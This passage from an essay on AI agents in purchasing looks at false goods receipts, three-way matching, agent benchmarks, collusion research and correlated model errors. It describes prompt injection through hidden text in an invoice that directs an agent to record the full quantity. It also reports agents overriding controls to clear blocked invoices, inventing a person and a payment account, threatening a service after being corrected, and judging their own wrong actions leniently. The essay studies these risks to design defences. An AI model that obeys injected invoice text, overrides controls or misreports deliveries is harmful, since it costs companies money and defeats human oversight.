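| The agent infers it from the carrier's email | 100 | Passes | $100,000 | Yes |
| A dock worker counts and tells the agent, which posts the number | 65 | Fails | Nothing until someone resolves the exception | Yes |
| A dock worker counts and enters the number in the ERP system | 65 | Fails | Nothing until someone resolves the exception | No |

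The company loses $35,000 without anyone noticing only when the agent infers receipt from the carrier's email. The email may be true, since the carrier delivered every box it was given. The account for goods received but not yet invoiced also returns to zero, because the agent recorded $100,000 of goods and the supplier billed $100,000. A later stock count would find 35 laptops missing, but by then the shortage would look like theft from the storeroom.

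When the agent only copies the dock worker's count into the receipt, the company holds the invoice. The risk arises later, if the agent's job includes clearing blocked invoices. It may ask the supplier about the difference, be told that all 100 laptops left the warehouse, and replace the dock worker's count with 100. The invoice will then pass the match. The dock worker's message will still exist, but somebody would have to look for it.

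An agent that can't post or edit receipts can still follow up with the supplier and prepare the payment, but it can't record a delivery of 65 as 100. This protects the company only if the agent also can't remove payment blocks or switch off the requirement for a receipt. Binatti found that SAP users can sometimes do both in ways the company didn't intend.

The agent can also make the count unreliable without using the ERP system. If it messages the dock worker to ask "Can you confirm that the 100 laptops arrived?", a busy worker may just say yes. The agent should ask how many arrived, as in blind receiving.

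### Software has no reason to steal

One objection is that companies divide duties because employees may be dishonest, whereas an agent has no use for 20 laptops and nowhere to sell them. That is true, but a false receipt doesn't require a dishonest agent. It can have at least four other causes:

- Theft by a person who controls the agent: whoever can change the agent's instructions can use all of its permissions. An employee whom the company bars from both creating suppliers and approving their invoices could tell the agent to do both.
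- Error: the agent misreads a message, or assumes that goods arrived on the day they were due.
- Deception by a supplier: the supplier ships 65 laptops and sends a notice listing 100, which the agent copies.
- Hidden instructions: the supplier puts text in an invoice, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the agent to record the full order as received. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one body of text, and may follow a command from the wrong part.

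The risk of hidden instructions in an invoice is the best reason to keep the two permissions apart. If the agent that reads invoices can also post receipts, a dishonest supplier may in effect be able to write both the invoice and the receipt, two of the three documents in the match. If the agent can't post receipts, hidden instructions might still get it to send an email it shouldn't, but the quantity received stays at 65.

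An agent can also do harm by pursuing the goal it was given. *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, suggests that agents focused on finishing their tasks may exploit loopholes and override controls. An agent told to reduce the number of blocked invoices could do it by raising the quantities on receipts, and the company would still lose $35,000 even though the agent gained nothing.

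In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which fixed rules set the suppliers' prices. They decided against letting a language model set the prices because an eloquent buyer could have talked it below its own minimum, so the model only writes the messages around each price. A three-way match also follows fixed rules, so a supplier cannot talk it into ignoring a mismatch and can only influence the numbers that go into it.

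### Suppliers that ship short

Most of the researchers behind that market work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the 18 they tested. Each model ran online shops for a simulated year, five times, starting with 100,000 yuan. It bought stock by negotiating with suppliers in chat.

Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent. Ninety-two of these cheated during the negotiation by combining inflated prices with a membership fee, a false promise of future discounts or an invented deadline. Thirty sent defective goods, and the other 30 charged for the full order but delivered only 60% to 70% of it. The agents' instructions warned that not all suppliers were honest, but the supplier directory contained nothing to indicate which ones were fraudulent.

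The agents paid in full as soon as they agreed a deal, so there was no invoice to hold and no three-way match. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents notice what arrives and stop buying from suppliers that cheat them. The table gives yearly averages for nine of the models.

| Model | Assets at year-end | Share of order spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Amount paid to them |
|---|---|---|---|
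| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.5% | ¥689,100 |
| Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 3.5% | ¥49,700 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 16.6% | ¥535,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 5.4% | ¥80,300 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 6.1% | ¥57,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.1% | ¥400 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ¥258,000 | 15.0% | ¥164,900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ¥130,000 | 12.6% | ¥89,400 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 20.1% | ¥13,100 |

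The last column shows money paid, which can exceed the money lost. For example, a buyer that pays ¥100 to a short-shipping supplier still gets ¥60 to ¥70 of goods. Across all the models, defective lots accounted for 53.4% of the money paid to fraudulent suppliers, and short shipments accounted for the next largest share.

The ranking of the models is not very reliable. For 15 of the 18, the share spent on fraudulent suppliers had a standard deviation across the five years that was larger than its average. GLM 5.2 spent 2.0% on fraudulent suppliers at its "high" reasoning setting and 19.7% at its "max" setting. Longer reasoning is unlikely to have caused a tenfold increase, so chance probably explains much of the gap.

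The finding that a profitable agent can be a careless buyer is more robust. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. A company that judged it by profit might never ask about the ¥689,100.

Claude Opus 4.7 placed only one order with a fraudulent supplier in its five years. This shows that avoiding such suppliers is possible, but not that the model checked its deliveries. It placed about 74 orders a year, compared with 282 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and rarely bought from the fraudulent suppliers it contacted. Fan and colleagues note that their data can't distinguish an agent that recognized a supplier as fraudulent from one that stopped writing to it for some other reason.

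In one documented case of short delivery, an agent running on GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at ¥112 each from a supplier called Vertex Supply. Six days later, a notice reported that 103 had arrived. No message showed the two numbers side by side, and the agent never compared its warehouse stock with its orders. The 47 missing packs cost it ¥5,264. It placed 17 orders with short-shipping suppliers that year.

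An ordinary three-way match would have caught this if the supplier had billed for all 150. An ERP system also keeps the order for as long as the company needs it, whereas the benchmark deletes the oldest parts of an agent's conversation when it grows too long. By the time the ibuprofen arrived, the agent may have lost its record of the order unless it had saved a note.

However, the task is easier in the simulation than it would be at a real company because the arrival notices are always accurate, so the agent only had to compare two numbers. At a real loading dock, someone would have to count the goods to get the figure of 103, and the supplier's own message would probably have listed 150.

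The agents also didn't seem to learn much from bad deliveries. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice in the year. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers took a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. Fan and colleagues point out that no message named the supplier behind a bad lot, so the agent just ended up with less money.

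Sometimes the agent did check, but too early. Before reordering a smartphone, GPT-5.5 looked up its return history and found that customers had returned none of the four sold so far. It ordered 20 more, but returns in the simulation take three to seven days, and ten days later customers were returning half the phones sold from the first lot. A clerk counting boxes would also have missed the problem, which was the quality of the phones.

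### Expected deliveries and actual ones

An agent can also record goods as received before they arrive, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The clearest examples come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had language models run a simulated vending machine. Those models are long out of date, but their mistake is close to the one in the argument.

After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On that date it usually treated the goods as delivered, although they might not arrive until later in the day. It then told a second program to stock the machine, and the program reported nothing to stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro all had runs that failed this way. In one of them, Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

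The agents had inferred the delivery from the order paperwork, and they discovered the mistake only because they tried to move the goods. If an agent had instead posted a goods receipt in an ERP system, the software would have accepted it, and the company could have paid an invoice for goods that were still on a truck.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. Failing to record a delivery can therefore also cause problems, although an honest supplier will at least object.

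*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on running 20 vending machines from one warehouse for 180 simulated days. In one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites while an order was still on its way. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total but had not checked whether they included the products it wanted. The software rejected all 49 of its requests, and the agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery.

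Another case from Shi and colleagues suggests that a correction may not last. GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for four units of a product when only three were left. After the software rejected the requests, the agent sent the three units to one site. Five days later it made the same four requests again. The agent had failed to check stock, not recorded a false receipt, and the paper presents the case as an illustration without estimating how common such failures are. Still, a company that corrects one of an agent's receipts shouldn't assume that the next will be right.

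In both simulations and in E-Commerce Bench, the agent pays when it orders, so none of the three measures how often an agent would post a false receipt that releases a payment. They show that agents sometimes act as if they have goods they don't and often overlook shortages, and both errors would matter in a job that included posting receipts.

### Shops with real goods

An agent running a real shop made stranger errors. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the AI company's San Francisco office, which its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in 2025. Employees of Andon Labs, which also built Vending-Bench, restocked it. The agent once reported discussing restocking plans with someone at Andon Labs named Sarah, who did not exist. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

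These errors show that an agent can invent a receipt. The argument above slightly understates the risk because it covers only bad receipts that come from the order or the supplier. A receipt based on a conversation with Sarah would be independent of both the order and the invoice, but it would be worthless as evidence of delivery.

The shop did better in its second phase, with newer models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) credits much of this to making the agent follow procedures, such as looking up prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. This is some evidence that requiring an agent to consult a source can reduce guessing. The requirement probably wouldn't stop an agent from accepting a bad source. One employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's "CEO", and the agent believed it.

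The second phase can't show what happens when an agent controls every step, because people still handled the important ones. Anthropic did not give the agent access to a payment interface, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, so whoever unpacked a box could see what was in it.

Andon Labs later gave an agent wider authority. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports on Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna decides what to sell and at what price. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent makes most of its decisions, including inventory orders, without human input. The post mentions tinned seafood and greeting cards among the orders Luna approved.

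A three-way match can't catch an order for goods the shop doesn't need. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) lists repeated over-ordering of candles among the shop's problems. If the supplier delivers and bills for every candle on the order, all three documents agree and the match passes. Only someone who can refuse the order would prevent the waste. Luna also told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the shop doesn't sell tea. An agent's claim that it placed an order is therefore not proof that it did, and there is no reason to trust its claims about deliveries more.

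Spending limits can contain such mistakes. In late 2025 an earlier agent ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, starting with $1,000 and able to place orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The small balance probably mattered more than the limit on each order, because small orders can add up, as Jamie Petrone's purchases at Yale showed, and an agent can place them much faster than a person.

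### The invoice, the log and the missing laptops

One safeguard that may catch these mistakes is the supplier's invoice, which the agent doesn't write. Suppose the agent records 100 laptops at $1,000 each, but only 65 arrived. If the supplier honestly bills for 65, it will get $65,000 and the company loses no money. The account for goods received but not yet invoiced will still show the other $35,000, which leaves a trace of the mistake.

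That protection depends on the supplier billing honestly and accurately, and the company runs a three-way match so that it doesn't have to rely on that. If the supplier bills for 100 laptops, the agent's incorrect receipt will support the invoice. The $35,000 balance is also a risk, because if the supplier later bills for the other 35 laptops without sending them, that invoice will pass the match.

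The log of the agent's actions would be a better safeguard than Epsilon's paper forms. A clerk who copies the quantity from a packing slip leaves no sign of having done so, but an agent's log can include the email it read just before it posted a receipt for 100. An auditor could therefore search for every receipt that was posted without a count.

Even so, an agent can post a receipt and clear an invoice within seconds, before anyone reads the log. Unless the company checks the source of each receipt before it pays, it can use the log only to find losses afterwards. The log may also not show who did what. KPMG warns that shared service accounts, which are logins that several programs use, can weaken the audit trail. If one agent places orders and another posts receipts through the same login, the ERP system will record a single user.

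If the company pays 30 days after it receives an invoice, employees who were expecting laptops have time to complain before the payment goes out. This is probably the best answer to the claim that nobody but the agent looks at the goods, though it works less well for stock that nobody in particular is waiting for.

A complaint also has to reach someone who can act on it. If employees report missing equipment to the agent that confirmed delivery, it may look up its own receipt and reply that all 100 laptops arrived. In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that Sarah didn't exist, the agent threatened to find another restocking service.

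### What agents on sale can do

Companies can already buy software that handles the ambiguous messages from which an agent might infer a delivery. Duvo sells agents that run on Anthropic's models and work across a company's existing systems. In Anthropic's *Duvo automates enterprise operations across legacy systems with Claude*, Duvo's chief executive praises the model for interpreting a supplier email that "half-confirms a delivery while raising a pricing dispute", working through SAP screens with dozens of fields, and making judgment calls on exceptions without inventing business rules.

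This customer story promotes both companies, so it is weak evidence of how well the agents perform, though better evidence of what buyers want them to do. An email that only partly confirms a delivery is a poor basis for a goods receipt, but an agent that can read the email and operate SAP could post a receipt from it if its login has permission.

When an agent works through the same screens as employees, its login determines what it can do more than the product's list of features does. A company could buy an agent to answer suppliers' questions and, to save time, give it a purchasing clerk's login. If the clerk can both place orders and record deliveries, the agent can too.

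COSO and KPMG both describe invoice matching as a typical use for agents. KPMG's example of a simple agent performs a three-way match under business rules. In its more complex example, a coordinating agent assigns matching, discrepancy research and vendor communication to specialized agents, then sends the resolved issue for final approval.

Neither example requires an agent to post receipts, and an agent that only compares three existing records leaves them independent. The risk grows when an agent also resolves differences between them. In the laptop example, the agent researching the discrepancy would find 65 on the receipt and 100 on the invoice, and the vendor would tell the agent writing to it that 100 had shipped. If either agent can edit the receipt, the person giving final approval may see three documents that agree.

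KPMG thinks such workflows could undermine segregation of duties by "collapsing traditionally separate roles into a single orchestrated process". It says the risk is greater when the agents share a model, because one flaw can then affect all of them. KPMG gives no cases or figures, and it sells advice on these risks, so this is informed opinion rather than a finding. But companies already divide the permissions it is worried about among different employees.

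The agent may also come with an ERP system the company already uses. KPMG says companies should treat turning on such an agent as more than enabling a feature, because they may be unable to see or control how the vendor governs the model. Many companies rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an outside auditor examines a service provider's controls that affect customers' financial reporting. KPMG warns that a standard report may not cover the risks that agents add.

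KPMG suggests asking whether each agent has its own user ID with specific permissions, and whether anyone checked for conflicting duties before the company deployed it. Both questions are fairly easy to answer, because the company can list the agent's permissions in the ERP system just as it would an employee's. Finding out where the number in each goods receipt came from takes more work, because someone has to pick some receipts that the agent posted and find out who counted the goods.

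## When a second checker is independent of the first

A company that doesn't want the same agent to order laptops and confirm their delivery can have another agent or a person confirm the delivery. This helps only if the new checker would not make the same mistake about the same delivery. The fewer sources of error two checkers share, the more independent they are.

### What two checkers can share

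Human checkers can share interests, a superior or a source of information. AI agents can also share an underlying model, instructions, credentials (the logins and keys that let them act) and inputs. The table gives one way each shared factor could lead both checkers to accept 100 laptops when only 65 of the 100 ordered have arrived.

| Shared | How both checkers come to accept 100 laptops |
|---|---|
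| Interests | The buyer and the receiving clerk split the extra $35,000 with the supplier |
| Superior | A manager tells the clerk what to record, as Kayricka Wortham told her subordinates at Amazon what to enter |
| Information | Both people read the packing slip, which lists 100, and neither opens the boxes |
| Model | Both agents take "delivered" in a carrier's email to mean delivered in full |
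| Instructions | The company tells both agents to assume a complete delivery unless someone complains |
| Credentials | The ordering agent can use the receiving agent's login, and posts the receipt itself |
| Inputs | Both agents read an invoice with hidden text telling them to accept the full quantity |

Independence is a matter of degree. A buyer and a clerk who report to different managers still answer to the same chief executive, but this matters only if the chief executive is cheating.

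Separate accounts alone do not make two checkers independent. A company could create one login for ordering and another for receiving, then run both from the same model with the same instructions and mailbox. The ERP system would list two users, and an auditor checking permissions would find no conflict. But if the supplier's notice wrongly lists 100 laptops, both agents will probably accept that number. Separate logins are still useful because they can stop the ordering agent from posting a receipt, and they let an auditor see which agent did what.

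### The chance that both miss a shortage

Call p the chance that a checker misses a shortage, and r the correlation between the two checkers' misses. If r is 0, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If r is 1, they always miss the same deliveries. The chance that both miss a given shortage is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, the chance that both miss it is p² + r × p(1 − p). This follows from scoring each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the covariance of the two scores is r × p(1 − p). The product of the scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance of a joint miss. That average equals the product of the two averages, p², plus the covariance.

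The table uses the 200 short deliveries from the earlier example and two checkers who each miss 5% of shortages.

| r | Chance that both miss | Chance that one misses if the other has | Shortages missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | about 2.6% | 52.5% | about 5 |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 10 |

One checker alone would miss 10. An independent colleague reduces this twentyfold, while a colleague with a correlation of 0.5 only about halves it.

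The formula assumes that the company pays only if both checkers approve. If either one can release the invoice, adding a second checker lets more shortages through: two independent checkers will between them wrongly approve nearly 10% of them.

It also assumes that both have the same failure rate. With different rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail is p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), and r can't reach 1. For example, if one checker misses 5% of shortages and the other misses 20%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.46, because they can't both miss more than the 5% that the better checker misses.

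Two further assumptions are harder to satisfy. The first is that r, which is an average over past deliveries, also holds for future ones. A dishonest supplier that learns which shortages get past both checkers will send more of those. The second is that p stays the same when someone else is also checking. A clerk who knows a colleague will count again may well count less carefully.

### Why a supervisor may side with the supervised

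*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper version of a model he published in 1986, gives the usual economic account of collusion. The model has three parties: an owner, a supervisor who reports to the owner, and a worker whom the supervisor watches. In Tirole's example, the worker makes parts, and the owner can't see which are faulty. The supervisor, a production engineer, examines a sample and reports the number of faults.

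If the engineer and the worker can't make a secret deal, the owner can easily get the worker to take care. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

The worker and the engineer can undo this arrangement with a secret deal. Reported faults now cost the worker money, so the worker will offer the engineer something to leave them out. The engineer's wage is the same either way, so agreeing loses the engineer nothing. In this example the engineer would always report few faults, and Tirole concludes that the owner would do better not to hire one.

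He adds that this extreme result doesn't hold in general. If the owner later observes something related to the true quality, he can tie the engineer's pay to it. A company buying laptops could use a later stock count this way, if it can tell a short delivery from a theft in the storeroom.

At the loading dock, the clerk is the supervisor and the supplier is the party that may want to hide a shortage. The clerk earns the same wage whether they record 65 laptops or 100, while the supplier gains $35,000 if the clerk records 100. The company could outbid the supplier by paying clerks for each shortage they find, but a reward large enough to match any bribe would cost about as much as the missing laptops and would tempt clerks to hide laptops and report them missing.

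Tirole expects most such payments to take forms other than money, because an owner who discovers a cash bribe has evidence of the deal. His examples include workers who spare their foreman strikes and complaints, and defense contractors who hire the officials they have dealt with. Nobody can enforce these bargains in court, so they depend on the two sides dealing with each other repeatedly. He therefore recommends rotating supervisors or using outside auditors, who have less time to build up favors. He concedes that outsiders are expensive and often have limited access to the facts. Much of his evidence is what he calls casual observation, so the model is more useful for understanding how collusion works than for estimating how common it is.

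*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added the case in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. A clerk may find this offer more tempting, because they could take a favor for skipping the count and then truthfully say they saw no shortage.

### Pairs who lie together

Laboratory experiments give some idea of whether people cheat less or more when they share a task. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had 20 pairs of participants in Germany roll dice 20 times each. Player A rolled and reported a number. Player B saw that number, then rolled and reported a number too. Both rolled in private, so nobody could check their reports. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything.

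These pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, compared with the roughly 16.7% expected from honest pairs. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55% of rounds, so people lied more when they had a partner. Half of the B players reported a match in every round.

Paying B a fixed €1 reduced reported matches to about 42% and the cost per round from €8.56 to €2.80. Matches were still reported far more often than honest play would produce, even though B gained nothing from the extra ones. Fixing A's pay had nearly the same effect, although B decides whether the numbers match. A company that pays its buyers and receiving clerks a joint bonus for having few blocked invoices creates a situation close to the original game, and putting just one group on a fixed wage might reduce the problem considerably.

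Later work suggests that the effect is real but smaller. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Wouda and colleagues repeated the main version and found a similar but weaker effect. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, people played face to face, and only those in B's role lied more in pairs than alone. However, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven studies, with plans registered in advance, that found no credible evidence that feeling committed to another person makes people more dishonest. That casts doubt on loyalty as the explanation, and the researchers suspect that effects throughout this field are smaller than earlier papers reported.

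### Two officials and one bribe

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested dual approval with 192 participants at the University of Munich. The experiment used a bribery game in which, unlike in dice games, players could picture the victims. One player could offer a bribe to an official. The official could accept it and then either keep the money and do nothing or deliver a favor, which harmed other people by more than the two players gained together. In some sessions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could veto the deal.

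With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals went through. With two, 47% went through when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of agreeing, about 6% would have gone through.

No value of r can explain this, because the formula gives at most 25% even with a correlation of 1. The officials in pairs must have become more willing to take part, contrary to the assumption that p stays the same. Schikora interprets their messages as showing that arguments about profit crowded out arguments about other people. Pairs also seem to have been better at working out that an official who reliably delivers the favor will get more bribes in later rounds.

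In a small experiment at the University of Passau, communication made paired officials' decisions to accept a bribe more correlated but barely changed how often each official accepted. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, let some pairs chat for 30 seconds and kept others apart. Without contact, 50% of officials accepted, and both members of a pair accepted in 25% of cases, the rate expected if they decided independently. With the chat, 52% of officials accepted, but both accepted in 41% of cases, which implies a correlation of a little under 0.6. The exact figures deserve little weight because this was a student's seminar paper and the participants played for snacks.

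Horten wanted to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment, two people who couldn't talk to each other had to agree before either could bribe a single official. Pairs paid fewer bribes than individuals when the game was repeated, but not when people played it once. People often cite this experiment for the view that two pairs of eyes reduce bribery, but it tested pairs of payers, so it doesn't show that two officials take fewer bribes than one. It is consistent with the idea that people who can't confer restrain each other better.

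All of these officials judged the same offer with the same information, so they were more like two managers signing one order than like a buyer and a receiving clerk. The results are therefore stronger evidence against dual approval than against dividing ordering from receiving. But they still suggest that the buyer and the clerk should have as little as possible to discuss.

### Choosing the checker at random

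A buyer who can't predict which clerk will count a delivery can't easily arrange a false count in advance. Suppose a company has 12 receiving clerks, one of whom is colluding with the buyer, and draws a clerk at random for each delivery. On average, the accomplice will count only one short delivery in 12, and the chance of counting five in a row is about one in 250,000. The buyer could try to recruit more clerks, but any of them might be honest and report the attempt.

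The draw also shortens the relationships that Tirole's hidden favors depend on. His example is anonymous reviewing at academic journals, since author and referee deal with each other only once. Nash and Poland's payment device used a weaker version, in which managers activated different officers each day.

Random assignment doesn't make the second checker independent if the two checkers can talk after the draw. In Horten's study, officials got new partners at random in every round, yet half a minute of chat was enough for them to coordinate. A company should therefore pick the receiving clerk at random when the truck arrives and keep the buyer's name off the receiving screen. Someone other than the buyer has to control the draw.

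If a company assigns deliveries at random between only two clerks and one is an accomplice to fraud, the accomplice will still get about half of them. Even with 12 clerks, random assignment won't help if they all copy their counts from the packing slip or answer to the same corrupt manager. It also won't help to choose at random among ten AI agents that run on the same model and read the same mailbox.

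### How often different models make the same mistake

A company that wants a second agent can rent one from a different developer. But different models make correlated mistakes, so the second agent is a weaker safeguard than an independent checker would be.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Compared with the researchers' own ratings, the models' ratings tended to be off in the same direction.

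In the question sets, models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes overlapped more as models became more capable, using a measure that subtracts the agreement two independent models would show at the same accuracy. A company that replaces both its agents with better ones should therefore expect them to make fewer mistakes but to have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

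These agreement rates describe what happens once both models have failed, so they differ from the r in the formula, which describes how often the models fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured r for 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. For models from the same developer, the averages were 0.53 and 0.40.

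If the same correlations held for two agents that each miss 5% of shortages, the chance that both miss one would be:

| Pair of agents | Chance that both miss a shortage |
|---|---|
| Same developer | 2.2% to 2.8% |
| Different developers | 2.1% to 2.4% |
| Fully independent | 0.25% |

So a second agent would remove about half of the misses, and renting it from another developer would add little to that.

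Adding a third or a tenth agent would help less than these pairwise figures suggest. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. Every model seems to fail on certain problems, and an average over pairs doesn't show how many there are. Some of the 17 could have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong.

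Models' errors are also correlated in numerical estimation, which is a little closer to counting. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of unknown quantities. The average errors of two models correlated at 0.83, or at about 0.65 after adjusting for a few enormous numbers, and models from the same family were no more alike than others. Asking the same model repeatedly averaged out its random variation but not its consistent error on each question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations concern the size of errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they also suggest that the models' errors are not independent.

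A majority vote among agents can also be less accurate than the best single agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. A company using several agents to check deliveries could instead hold the invoice whenever any agent disagrees, which would catch errors that only a minority of agents notice. But this would also hold many more correct invoices, and clerks who see mostly false alarms tend to start releasing everything.

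### From exam questions to deliveries

Every model taking a test gets the same questions, so the correlations measure the similarity between the models themselves. When agents check a delivery, the company chooses what each of them reads, and that choice probably matters more than the choice of model.

Suppose a supplier ships 65 laptops but sends a notice listing 100. If two agents from different developers both rely on the notice, both will record 100, and r is close to 1 for shortages of this kind. Now suppose one agent reads the notice while another, running on the same model, reads a dock worker's count of 65. The second agent only has to copy a number, which current models do very reliably, so its mistakes will mostly be the dock worker's, and these are unrelated to the supplier's notice.

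Test questions are also chosen to be difficult, whereas reading "65" in a message is easy. An agent's task is harder when the number is missing and it has to decide whether to stop or guess, and the test results probably do carry over to that case. In the Colombian study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one option was attractive. For an agent with no count, the quantity on the order, 100, is a very attractive answer. If two models both guess, they will most likely both guess 100, and the match will pass.

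Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A checking agent that repeats the ordering agent's reasoning from the same email would likewise approve any mistake it would have made itself.

### Agents that go easy on their own work

Even when a model could spot a mistake, it may judge it too generously. Models tend to overrate their own output, which researchers call self-preference. Goel and colleagues showed that they also overrate the output of models similar to them. They had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the same questions and the small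 Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

Newer models show the same tendency. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how well AI agents had handled customers' complaints, and each favored its own family most. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other three, so its strength varies between models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in models that judge descriptions of images, which could also affect agents that assess photographs of a delivery.

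Most of these studies are about judging quality, which leaves room for taste, while comparing a receipt for 65 with an invoice for 100 leaves none. Self-preference is more likely to matter when an agent reviews a decision, such as whether an unclear email justified posting a receipt. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) is more worrying on this point because it found that models judged actions more leniently when they took them to be their own, most of all when the actions were incorrect code or harmful actions on a computer. An agent that reviews its own receipts would therefore be most lenient when the receipt is wrong.

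As one remedy, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes that an evaluator grade signals recorded in external systems and ignore the agent's own account of what it did. But in purchasing, a goods receipt that the agent posted is still the agent's own account, even though it sits in an external system.

Giving the reviewer its own evidence isn't enough either if it also sees the first verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that inspected the result of a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also been given a false note from an earlier "expert" screening. It deferred to the note and failed the job, while the other passed it. Similarly, a receiving agent that starts with the message "delivery confirmed complete" could see a count of 65 and still accept 100. As in blind receiving, the checker should record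 its own result before it sees anyone else's.

### The person who approves a summary

Many companies would rather have a person approve what the agent has done, and there is some reason to expect a person and a machine to fail on different cases. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) looked at predictions of how much work software projects would take. In the one dataset that included human estimates, the errors of three statistical models correlated with each other at 0.92 on average, but with the human errors at only 0.31 to 0.34. However, those were simple statistical models, and the paper points out that a low correlation doesn't prove that people had separate information.

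That advantage disappears if the person sees only the agent's summary. Suppose the screen shows "100 ordered, 100 received, 100 billed, match passed" and a button marked "Approve". The approver can notice that the company never wanted 100 laptops, or that the price looks high, but can't tell from the screen that only 65 arrived. The approver will miss any error in the summary that the agent missed, so r is effectively 1 for those errors, however careful the approver is.

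Adding a link to the evidence helps only if people open it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, and the hospital studies described earlier suggest how strongly a displayed answer can influence people. Ultrasound operators adjusted far more measurements toward the machine's expected value than away from it. Nurses carried out nearly all their required double-checks, but only about 1% of those checks were fully independent. None of these people was approving an AI agent's purchases, so the studies don't show how often an approver would accept a false receipt. If anything, an approver who has seen hundreds of correct summaries in a row has less reason to look than a nurse does.

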